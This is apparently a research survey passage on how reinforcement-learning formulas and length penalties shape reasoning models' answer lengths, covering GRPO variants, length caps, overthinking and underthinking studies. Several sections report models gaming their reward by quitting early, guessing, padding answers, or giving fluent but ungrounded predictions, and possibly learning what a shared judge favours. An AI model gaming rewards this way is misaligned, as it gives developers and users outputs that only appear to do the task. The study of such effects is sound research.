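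A developer can also leave the token weights alone and change the average that rewards are measured against. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has used a length-weighted average since its model SWE-1.6. It reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that this significantly stabilises training.

In the group of eight answers above, the ordinary average reward is 0.5, but if each reward counts in proportion to the answer's length, the average is 2,000/8,000 = 0.25. Subtracting this average gives correct answers an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Multiplied by their 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, these advantages balance at +1,500 and −1,500, even though every token counts equally. If the formula doesn't divide by length, changing the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Weighting the baseline by length therefore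 removes the imbalance that Huang and colleagues describe without favouring short or long answers.

### Charging for drift at every token

PPO often subtracts a drift penalty at every token, which implicitly penalizes longer answers and may have limited their growth in the runs by Ye and colleagues. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which penalizes drift from a teacher model, averages the penalty over each answer's tokens to remove this effect. But averaging can reward padding. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total drift of 1, or 0.01 per token. Adding 100 tokens on which the model and its teacher agree leaves the total at 1 and halves the average. If the average counts towards the answer's score, the padded answer scores better.

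Fatemi and colleagues attribute a sharp drop in answer length to the drift penalty. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems. Every answer failed, so every advantage was zero and only the penalty remained. The model's answers soon fell below 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that short answers incurred a smaller penalty.

This explanation is incomplete. The starting model has zero drift at any answer length, so the penalty alone would not change it. Something else, perhaps small numerical errors, must have moved the model first. A shorter answer could then have reduced the penalty. In a second GRPO run on eight easy problems, the advantages also went to zero once the model solved them all, but they report that training stalled, not that answers collapsed. Developers can avoid the question by leaving the penalty out, as Liu and colleagues did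 for Dr. GRPO. They reasoned that a reward model becomes unreliable when a policy drifts far from the reward model's training data, while a check of the final answer does not.

### How much growth does the formula explain?

The formula's share of the change in length varies between runs, because correcting the formula changed length in both directions. Dr. GRPO gave shorter answers than GRPO, while LUSPO gave answers 51% and 63% longer than GSPO on the two text models. An effect that large matters when comparing answer lengths across models trained in different ways.

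Under Dr. GRPO, answers still grew longer while the reward was rising, possibly because longer attempts succeeded more often, though training could also have reinforced some padding. Dr. GRPO mainly removed the growth that continued after the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. In that experiment, the formula explains much of the late growth but little of the early growth.

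Liu and colleagues suggest that dividing by length also contributed to the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. They also found that its base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify" before any reinforcement learning, so those habits need not have come from the reward or the formula. To measure the formula's effect, researchers would need to repeat such a run from the same base model and remove only the division by length. Until then, the best warning sign that the formula is responsible is that wrong answers keep getting longer after accuracy has stopped improving.

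## What happens when the reward charges for length?

Penalizing length usually makes answers shorter. In models that already reason at great length, developers have cut the number of tokens by half or more with little or no loss of accuracy. In other experiments, similar penalties reduced answers to a few words or eventually made wrong answers longer. The result depends largely on whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers, how the training formula rescales the reward, and how well the model could already reason.

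### When quitting pays

Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ the number of tokens, and $c$ the charge per token. The simplest design charges every rollout:

$$r = y - cL.$$

Lamparth and colleagues used this design on chat answers, where it also made the model overconfident. A success-gated penalty charges only correct answers, so every wrong answer scores zero:

$$r = y\,(1 - cL).$$

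A hard cap charges nothing up to a limit $K$ and gives zero reward beyond it:

$$r = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } L \le K,\\ 0 & \text{if } L > K.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it works for 4,000 tokens, and each token lowers the reward by 0.0001. The model could also stop at once, or make a 100-token guess that is right 20% of the time. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

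| | Stop at once | Guess | Full attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on every rollout | 0 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Success-gated penalty | 0 | 0.198 | 0.18 |
| Hard cap at 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hard cap at 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the length penalty applies to every rollout, the full attempt earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so stopping at once is better. The attempt beats stopping only when its chance of success is above 40%. If the penalty applies only to successful rollouts, the attempt earns 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and stopping earns nothing, so stopping is never the better choice here. But the guess earns slightly more than the attempt, so this penalty can still reward guessing. A length cap changes the choice only if the full attempt exceeds it, in which case the attempt earns nothing.

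The designs also differ when every rollout in a group fails. Suppose four wrong answers have 500, 1,000, 4,000 and 4,500 tokens. If the length penalty applies to every rollout, they score −0.05, −0.10, −0.40 and −0.45. The average is −0.25, so the shortest answer has an advantage of +0.20. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which raises this to +1.13. For comparison, a correct answer gets +1 when half its group is correct and the reward ignores length. Training therefore reinforces the shortest answer, whether the model gave up after 500 tokens or made a short but mistaken attempt. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because it shrinks the rewards and their spread by the same factor. With the other two designs, all four answers score zero, so the group provides no training signal about length.

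### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a success-gated penalty that compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem:

$$r = y\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \bar L_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{correct}}}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar L_{\text{correct}}$ and $s_{\text{correct}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A correct answer of average length loses $\alpha/2$, whether the problem takes 500 tokens or 10,000, and no correct answer loses more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a 30% chance of success therefore gives an expected reward of at least 0.24.

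DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. After 100 rounds of training with a length penalty, its answers on GSM8K were about 50% shorter, with similar accuracy. On MATH they fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy dropped by one point. On AIME 2024 they became 16% shorter, and accuracy rose slightly. A stronger penalty cut AIME answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Training also shortened the model's answer to "How much is 1+1?" from more than a page to a few tokens.

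The model seems to have cut unnecessary text, since the largest savings came on the easiest problems, where it had the most to trim, and accuracy barely changed. The penalty didn't cause all of the shortening, because training without it ($\alpha = 0$) also shortened answers on MATH and AIME. Compared with that run, training with $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. Accuracy fell further at $\alpha = 0.4$, which Arora and Zanette attribute to answers shrinking too fast for the model to adapt.

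They also left out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, and this turned out to be critical. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their average is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so after the division the shortest answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73.$$

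The penalty strength $\alpha$ cancels out, so a gentle penalty gives the same push on these problems as a harsh one. That push toward the shortest correct answer can be stronger than the usual push toward a correct answer over a wrong one. When Arora and Zanette put the division back, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a penalty that varies gradually with length with a reward that changes in a single step at a target length. Their method, LASER-D, adjusts the target during training and penalises long answers more on easy questions. They tested it on five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 5.3 points while token use fell by 64%. The shorter traces contained fewer redundant rounds of self-checking.

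### Capping length

A hard cap is the crudest of the three designs, and earlier attempts with it had often lost accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute that loss to the optimisation, not the cap. They took two models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained them further with a cap of 4,000 tokens, although the larger one had been averaging 7,747 tokens on their benchmarks. At the start, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half the training problems, mostly because every one ran past the cap. With ordinary GRPO, answers got shorter and accuracy kept falling.

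The DLER recipe makes three fixes. The first divides advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch, because the cap made the spread within each group noisy. This raised AIME 2024 scores by about three points at roughly the same length. The second raises the upper clipping limit. Ordinary clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The third drops problems on which all the rollouts succeed or all fail. With this filter, answers shrank at first and then grew back toward the cap, instead of settling at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

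| Model | Cap | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4,000 | 10,499 → 2,466 | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 4,000 | 7,747 → 2,405 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Nemotron-8B | 6,000 | 5,996 → 2,735 | 66.4% → 63.5% |

Both DeepSeek models also improved on the other four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cap with more elaborate length penalties and kept the same recipe, the penalties only traded accuracy against length. This is good evidence that the optimisation had caused much of the earlier loss. The cap may still lower accuracy, because the table compares each model with itself before this training, and training on maths problems can raise accuracy on its own and hide a loss from the cap. Nemotron-8B, the strongest of the three at the start, lost accuracy on AIME, which Liu and colleagues attribute to public training problems that are too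 easy for it. They recovered the loss by taking only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them down and adding them to the original model. This raised the average length to 3,237 tokens.

Much of the reduction in length came from wrong answers. On AIME, the 7B model's wrong answers fell from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. The model may have spent fewer steps on problems it couldn't solve anyway, or it may have stopped too early on problems it could have solved. The original 7B model needed 16 attempts per problem to solve 25 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while the capped one needed 256, which hints that it sometimes stopped too early. The capped model was still faster overall, taking 85 seconds per problem against 221.

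Since the two models had almost the same average accuracy, the capped model must have become more reliable on some problems and less likely to solve some of the hardest. The cap may have removed long attempts that occasionally worked. But training for correctness can also concentrate a model's successes on fewer problems without any cap, so a run of the same recipe with a much higher limit would be needed to test whether the cap was responsible.

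### How the same penalty trimmed and then collapsed

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) applied Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 0.2$ to Qwen3-8B. It worked well for about 40 updates, but then accuracy fell abruptly.

| | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 95.4%, 2,370 tokens | 74.1%, 15,326 tokens |
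| Penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 95.4%, 1,323 tokens | 71.9%, 9,266 tokens |
| Penalty, after further training | 68.5% | 94.6%, 250 tokens | 32.1%, 2,037 tokens |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 95.5%, 1,114 tokens | 74.4%, 8,714 tokens |

The collapsed model was still nearly as good at the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K with about a tenth of the tokens, so even this extreme cut removed mostly unnecessary text there. On AIME, it removed reasoning that the model needed, which a developer who tracked only GSM8K would have missed.

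Dai and colleagues argue that the length penalty came too early for problems the model had not yet mastered. Their remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the problems in each batch by how often the model solves them and applies the penalty only to the top 20%. Answers to the rest are rewarded only for correctness. With this change, training stayed stable for at least 100 updates.

The division by the spread is another possible explanation. Arora and Zanette used the same $\alpha$ without the division and saw only modest losses, whereas Dai and colleagues kept the division. GRPO-λ keeps it too, but applies the penalty to far fewer problems. Because both of Dai and colleagues' penalised runs divided by the spread, comparing them can't separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

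### Charging wrong answers from the start

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, used a length reward that depends on where an answer falls between the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}.$$

A correct answer gets a length reward $\lambda$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets $\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is negative and zero otherwise, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. Moonshot added this reward only after a stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, because applying it earlier had slowed training.

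In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied a length-aware reward from the start of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, itself trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on maths. The table gives accuracy and the average answer length at the end of training.

| Reward | Logic puzzles | Maths |
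|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens |
| Kimi's length reward from the start | 9%, 33 tokens | 0%, 9 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68%, 843 tokens | 35.5%, 1,537 tokens |
| ThinkPrune, a penalty above a length limit | 76%, 793 tokens | 45.8%, 1,621 tokens |
| Short-RL | 93%, 535 tokens | 48.0%, 1,700 tokens |

Two more maths experiments with Kimi's reward also ended with answers of eight or nine tokens and an accuracy of about zero. These experiments applied the reward from the start of training, which Moonshot avoided, so they don't show that Kimi k1.5 itself was badly trained.

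The logic model had apparently learned to guess. Each person in these puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies, so random guessing solves 25% of two-person puzzles, 12.5% of three-person ones and 3% of five-person ones. The collapsed model solved 21%, 16% and 8% respectively. The maths models did worse than guessing, which would occasionally give the right answer. Nine tokens leave little room for an answer in the required format.

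Part of the explanation is that quitting can score better than trying. If correctness is worth 1 and the length reward has full weight, the longest answer in a group scores 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong. With a 30% chance of success it scores −0.2 on average, while a model that stops at once gets zero. Lowering the weight makes quitting less attractive, but Yuan and colleagues found that even a weight as low as 0.01 did not reliably fix the problem. When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward still favours the shorter ones. The pressure to shorten also has no natural stopping point, because the longest answer receives the full penalty even when all the answers to a problem have between 20 and 30 tokens.

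Short-RL, the remedy by Yuan and colleagues, penalizes length only in correct answers. It exempts those within 100 tokens of the shortest correct one (200 on the logic puzzles), so answers already near that length aren't pushed to get shorter. It also switches the length reward off whenever accuracy in a batch falls more than five points below the best so far. Removing the exemption made answers shorter but less accurate, and removing the accuracy switch also lowered accuracy.

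Arora and Zanette's penalty did much worse here than in their own experiments, losing about 12 points on maths. These runs were longer and used GRPO, which normally includes the division that Arora and Zanette removed.

### Fluent guesses in a shopping app

A model can also learn to make guesses that look competent. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile team, 2026) describes a model that reads a shopper's recent clicks and purchases, writes a short rationale, and predicts the shopper's next search. More than one prediction may be reasonable, so the reward combines how well the prediction matches the actual search, how well the shopper's behaviour supports it, and a score from a separate language model that isn't given the rationale's length.

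The team started each run from the same policy and changed the reward.

| Reward | Quality | Outright failures | Median rationale (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 65.5% | 8.5% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| Quality minus a charge on every rollout | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Charge only on good answers, above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| The same with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
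| The same with automatic adjustment of the charge | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
| Complete design | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

Applying the length penalty to every rollout seemed to work very well at first, with quality reaching 72.8% at a median length of six tokens. By the end, only 0.2% of answers included a rationale, and the model was predicting plausible searches that had little to do with the shopper. The predictions were more fluent than under the quality-only reward (0.806 against 0.764, out of 1), but their grounding in the shopper's behaviour had fallen from 0.762 to 0.388.

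Penalizing length only in good answers restored the rationales, and setting a separate length threshold for each input then shortened them. The threshold is based on the shorter good answers to the same input, and answers shorter than that get no extra reward. Like Group Relative Reward Rescaling, the complete design scales the reward down for excess length instead of subtracting a penalty. It also scales the reward down less when a shorter answer would otherwise score higher than a clearly better one.

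The later gains are harder to interpret because the same judge helps compute the reward and measure quality, so a policy could have learned some of what that judge scores highly. The collapse under the simple length penalty is more convincing because failures rose on fixed checks, such as whether the answer contained exactly one search.

### When charging for length made answers longer

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained three Qwen3 models on MATH with GRPO, once with a charge for length and once with a bonus for it:

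$$r_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

The maximum length $L_{\max}$ was 6,144 tokens, and both incentives were strong. Under the length penalty, a 4,000-token attempt has a higher expected reward than stopping immediately only if its chance of success is above 65%. Under the length bonus, a wrong answer that fills the whole limit gets as much reward as a correct answer of almost no length.

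| Model | Charge for length | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Length fell, then collapsed after about update 35 | Length rose to near the limit, and only about 35% of answers reached a conclusion |
| Qwen3-4B | Length fell, then rose again as wrong answers grew | Length rose and stayed high, and fewer answers reached a conclusion |
| Qwen3-8B | Length fell and stayed low, with a small late rise | Length rose to near the limit, and about 40% of answers reached a conclusion |

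The same length penalty caused a collapse in the smallest model, backfired in the middle one and mostly just shortened the largest model's answers. In the 1.7B model, accuracy dropped substantially even among answers that reached a conclusion, so the penalty had removed some reasoning the model needed. In the 8B model, accuracy on such answers stayed high.

The 4B model's correct answers kept getting shorter while its wrong ones grew, even though every extra token reduced the reward. Fewer answers reached a conclusion, but those that did were about as accurate as before. He and colleagues conjecture that the length penalty rewarded cutting steps without protecting those that move a solution forward. The model then lost the ability to complete some solutions and drifted into incoherent text. GRPO's division by length, which favours long wrong answers, may have contributed, but the researchers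 did not run the experiment without it.

The bonus for length mostly produced padding and truncated answers. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, and the traces contained more sentences with words that often mark a return to earlier work. In one answer, the model calculated a room's perimeter, wrote "Wait", and repeated the same calculation. In another, it used 5,193 tokens on 6 + 6/2. The increase in these words would be weak evidence of padding on its own, since checking can be useful, but the share of finished answers also fell, which shows that much of the extra text did not help.

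He and colleagues also examined how accuracy varied with length before any training. They sampled 64 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and compared each answer's length with the average length of the correct answers to that question. On questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average correct length and fell as answers got shorter or longer. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easier questions and stayed low on harder ones.

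Sorting the questions by accuracy produces part of this pattern. Accuracy has little room to vary with length on questions the model answers correctly more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. The peak in the middle group is more informative, because it means that wrong answers were more often unusually short or long than correct ones. That doesn't establish that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already stuck.

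After training with the length penalty, the model gave shorter and more accurate answers to many questions that it had solved 25% to 50% of the time before training. He et al. take this as a sign that extra steps had been overriding correct reasoning. But the training also rewarded correctness, which can raise accuracy by itself, and they compared these results with the untrained model, not with a model trained on correctness alone.

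Their own method, CARE, splits the 16 answers to a question into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. It lowers the reward for longer answers if the shorter half is more accurate and raises it if the longer half is. If the halves tie, as they do when all the answers are right or all are wrong, length doesn't affect the reward.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
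| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

These are averages over four maths benchmarks. CARE gave the highest accuracy and the shortest answers in all three cases, but rewarding correctness alone produced most of the same shortening. Training with that reward still put some pressure on length, because it cut answers off at 6,144 tokens.

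Favouring short answers can backfire even when the reward doesn't penalise length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem and trained on only the eight shortest. With both models they tried, answers ended up longer than they did without length control. They suspect dropping the long answers also removed the long failures that training would otherwise have discouraged.

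### When does a penalty harm learning?

In their main experiments, Nohara and colleagues trained several models with different penalties at different strengths and compared the resulting lengths and accuracies. One penalty was Arora and Zanette's. Another, called ALP, penalizes every rollout but multiplies the penalty by the share of rollouts that solved the problem. Under ALP, the full attempt in the example with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, the same as with a success-gated penalty. When every rollout fails, however, ALP keeps a small minimum penalty, so short failures still score best.

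Moderate length penalties gave the best accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning by imitation, but stronger penalties consistently lowered accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not. Nohara and colleagues suggest that a base model has to discover useful reasoning by writing long exploratory answers, and that a penalty suppresses these answers before the model has learned from them. This explanation fits Moonshot's decision to delay its length reward.

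Whether a length penalty only shortens answers or also lowers accuracy depends on how hard the problem is for the model, as well as on the model's earlier training. In later experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base eventually stopped benefiting from longer answers on AIME 2024, but on the harder AIME 2025 its accuracy kept rising from 13.3% to 21.5% as average length increased. Qwen3-1.7B, which could already reason, also kept improving on AIME 2025, from 27.4% to 35.6%.

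To see how accuracy was lost, they sampled each problem up to 64 times and checked whether the most common answer was correct. For policies that wrote very long responses, it usually was, but more of the sampled answers differed from it. A moderate length penalty can help such a policy by making it more consistent. For policies that wrote very short responses, the most common answer was wrong more often, and the sampled answers also varied. These policies no longer reached the solution reliably, and they seem to have been guessing much more than solving the problems concisely.

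Each penalty changed what the model learned as well as how long its answers were. Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the 1.5B model's results. Heavily penalised policies still did worse when every run had the same computing time, even though their shorter answers allowed more updates. The longest-writing policies were still less accurate even with double the evaluation limit, at 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the main reason.

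## Are overthinking and underthinking caused by reward?

Rewarding correct answers can make a model overthink, but a model can also learn to overthink by imitating another model's reasoning. We don't yet know whether reward causes underthinking. The question is harder to answer because researchers use "underthinking" to mean both jumping between ideas in a long answer and thinking too little about a hard problem.

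The best test would be to train one copy of a base model on rewards and another on example solutions, then compare all three models. Few experiments come close to this, and the best-known findings are from comparisons of unrelated models, or of right and wrong answers from the same model.

### Where the two terms come from

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used "overthinking" to mean heavy computation on problems that are very simple or already solved. When asked for 2 plus 3, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones (1,953% more). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had the answer after 39 tokens. It then wrote 12 more solutions, including one by subtraction and others in binary and Roman numerals, and finished after 901 tokens.

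The paper's main measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of an answer's tokens the model has written by the end of its first correct solution. An answer with no correct solution scores zero, and a model's score is the average over all problems. In QwQ's answer to 2 plus 3, the first correct solution ended after 39 of 901 tokens, so the answer scored 4.3%. On MATH500, QwQ scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 51.0%. Across three maths benchmarks, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the answers that contained a correct one.

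This measure counts every later check as waste, although a model can't be sure that its first solution is right. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the share of tokens spent on solutions that used a new approach. It was 35.8% for 2 plus 3 and about 70% on MATH500, so many of the extra solutions weren't just repetition. The conventional models in the comparison, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, differ from QwQ and R1 in much more than reward.

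*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines underthinking as leaving promising lines of reasoning too early. Reasoning models' wrong answers contained 418% more switches between lines of reasoning than their right ones, and 225% more tokens. Underthinking in this sense happens in long wrong answers, so it is not evidence that models write too little.

The underthinking score is the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after its first promising idea. An answer with no promising idea scores zero. In one answer of 7,681 tokens, the first idea would have worked and was complete by token 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. On AIME 2024, the average score was 65.0% for QwQ and 37.0% for R1.

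Wang and colleagues tested whether an idea was promising by giving it to two other models, along with the correct answer, and asking whether the idea could lead to that answer. By this test, more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising idea. But about 18% of ideas known to be wrong also passed the test. If those errors were independent, a wrong answer with six bad ideas would still have a 70% chance of seeming to contain a promising one. Errors on the same problem probably aren't independent, but they could still account for much of the result.

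An intervention gives better evidence that switching does harm. Making words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively", less likely during generation raised accuracy without retraining. This doesn't explain why the models switch so often. The closest thing to a comparison before and after reward training is between a preview version of R1 and the final version. The underthinking score fell from 75.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 but rose from 61.5% to 65.4% on the hardest MATH500 problems. The two versions may also differ in more than their reward training.

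### Why are wrong answers longer?

Fatemi and colleagues compared the average length in tokens of right and wrong answers.

| Model | MATH500, right | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

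Newer models show the same gap. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated parts of a logic textbook into a form a computer can check. Its median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median successful one.

Difficulty alone can make wrong answers longer than right ones. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one equally often. It always uses 1,000 tokens on the easy problem and gets it right 90% of the time, and always uses 10,000 on the hard one and gets it right 10% of the time. Its right answers average 1,900 tokens and its wrong ones 9,100, even though length doesn't affect accuracy on either problem.

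Comparing answers to the same question removes this effect but leaves a smaller gap. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AIME 2025 problems that models solved only some of the time. On 72% of these problems, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked the answers to each question by length and found that the correct ones were concentrated among the short and moderately long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls, much as He and colleagues found on problems of medium difficulty.

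Even within one question, a model may write more because it is already stuck, so a better test is to change how long it thinks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this on HiToM, a set of questions about what story characters believe about each other's beliefs. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%.

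This result is weaker than it looks, because the experiments limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens. R1's errors on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would fall. Many of the long incorrect responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. If so, stopping the reasoning earlier helped by leaving enough tokens for one.

Comparisons between models are even less informative. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, models that wrote more reasoning tended to pass less often (a correlation of −0.70 across ten models). Yet raising each model's own reasoning effort helped five of the ten, made no difference to four and harmed one. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015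 and succeeded 32% of the time. A stronger model may need less reasoning, so these comparisons are weak evidence about whether a weaker model would improve by writing less.

None of this evidence shows that reward is the cause. Calculating the loss in a way that favours long wrong answers could widen the gap, but the two models with the largest gaps in the table learned their long reasoning by imitating R1.

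### How much of a trace can go?

To measure wasted reasoning, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took correct traces from four reasoning models, cut them off after each step, and made the model answer. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the model first gave the right answer, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of eight cases, the median trace reached that point after its first step.

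A model that can answer correctly after one step might also have done so with no written reasoning, so the first step need not have contained the solution. On MATH-500, 91% of the steps in Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces were redundant for Qwen itself, but only 31% were redundant for GPT-4o-mini when it received the same partial traces. The method also stops at the first right answer, even if the model would have changed its answer a step later.

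Lorup (2026) used a stricter definition in *Concise-9B*, forcing Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 thinking tokens and finding the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. The model produced 54% of its thinking tokens after that point on a set of hard problems and 64% on a broader set.

Lorup then trained the model to write less. The model answered each training problem four times, and Lorup trained it to imitate the two shortest correct answers, along with a small number of answers it had worked out by comparing its own attempts. After two rounds, the new model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original. Of the thinking tokens it cut, 86% came after the answer had settled.

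The remaining 14% may have mattered on the hardest problems. When both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the other model, 15 of them in competition mathematics. The recipe saved only about 3% of tokens on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, so how much text can be removed varies between models.

Tokens written after the answer has settled are also easier to identify in hindsight than while the model is writing. Stopping every trace of the original model at the right point would have cut its tokens by 56% to 65% without changing any answers. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Some of the later thinking was therefore correcting mistakes, and a check that changes nothing on one problem may correct the answer to another.

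Huang and colleagues argue that models still have usable information about when to stop. Their search kept the four partial traces with the highest average log-probability per token and ended once one of them could plausibly stop. On 100 MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 92% right with an average of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens under ordinary sampling of a single trace. With a wide enough search, the marker that ends the reasoning was the most likely next token when it appeared.

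A version that ranked traces only by their latest token stopped sooner but got 79% right, so the way the search ranks traces matters. But searching for likely traces also avoids unlikely tokens that could lead to mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from better reasoning instead of stopping at a better point. The difference is also small, at eight problems out of 100.

These experiments show that much of a trace can be removed, but not why the model produced it. Measuring the removable share in the base model and after each stage of training would show whether reward increased it.

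### Comparing models before and after reward

*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, by Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), comes closest to showing that reward training causes overthinking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. For each trace, a program found the sentence where the correct answer first appeared, then counted the words associated with checking, both before and after that sentence. Both counts rose during training, as did accuracy.

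Among rollouts for the same prompt, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. GRPO therefore reinforces the unnecessary checking along with the reasoning that found the answer. Later rollouts contain more checking, which training can reinforce again.

The experiment followed one model from before reward training, so differences between models can't explain the growth. But it doesn't separate the reward's effect from that of GRPO's formula, and longer traces contain more checking words whatever made them longer.

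Wei and colleagues also edited successful rollouts, removing the thinking after a safe stopping point and scoring the edited version above the original. This made reasoning shorter without harming performance in maths, science and programming. The result only weakly supports their explanation, because scoring shorter versions higher would probably shorten answers whatever had caused the extra checking.

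Further reward training doesn't always make answers more wasteful. Huang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR, the same model after more reinforcement learning. They found no substantial difference in how far through a correct answer the right result first appeared. Since DeepScaleR also wrote much shorter answers on AIME 2024, reward may have shortened the useful and unnecessary parts about equally. The starting model had already learned to imitate R1's answers, so the comparison can't show where the patterns it copied came from.

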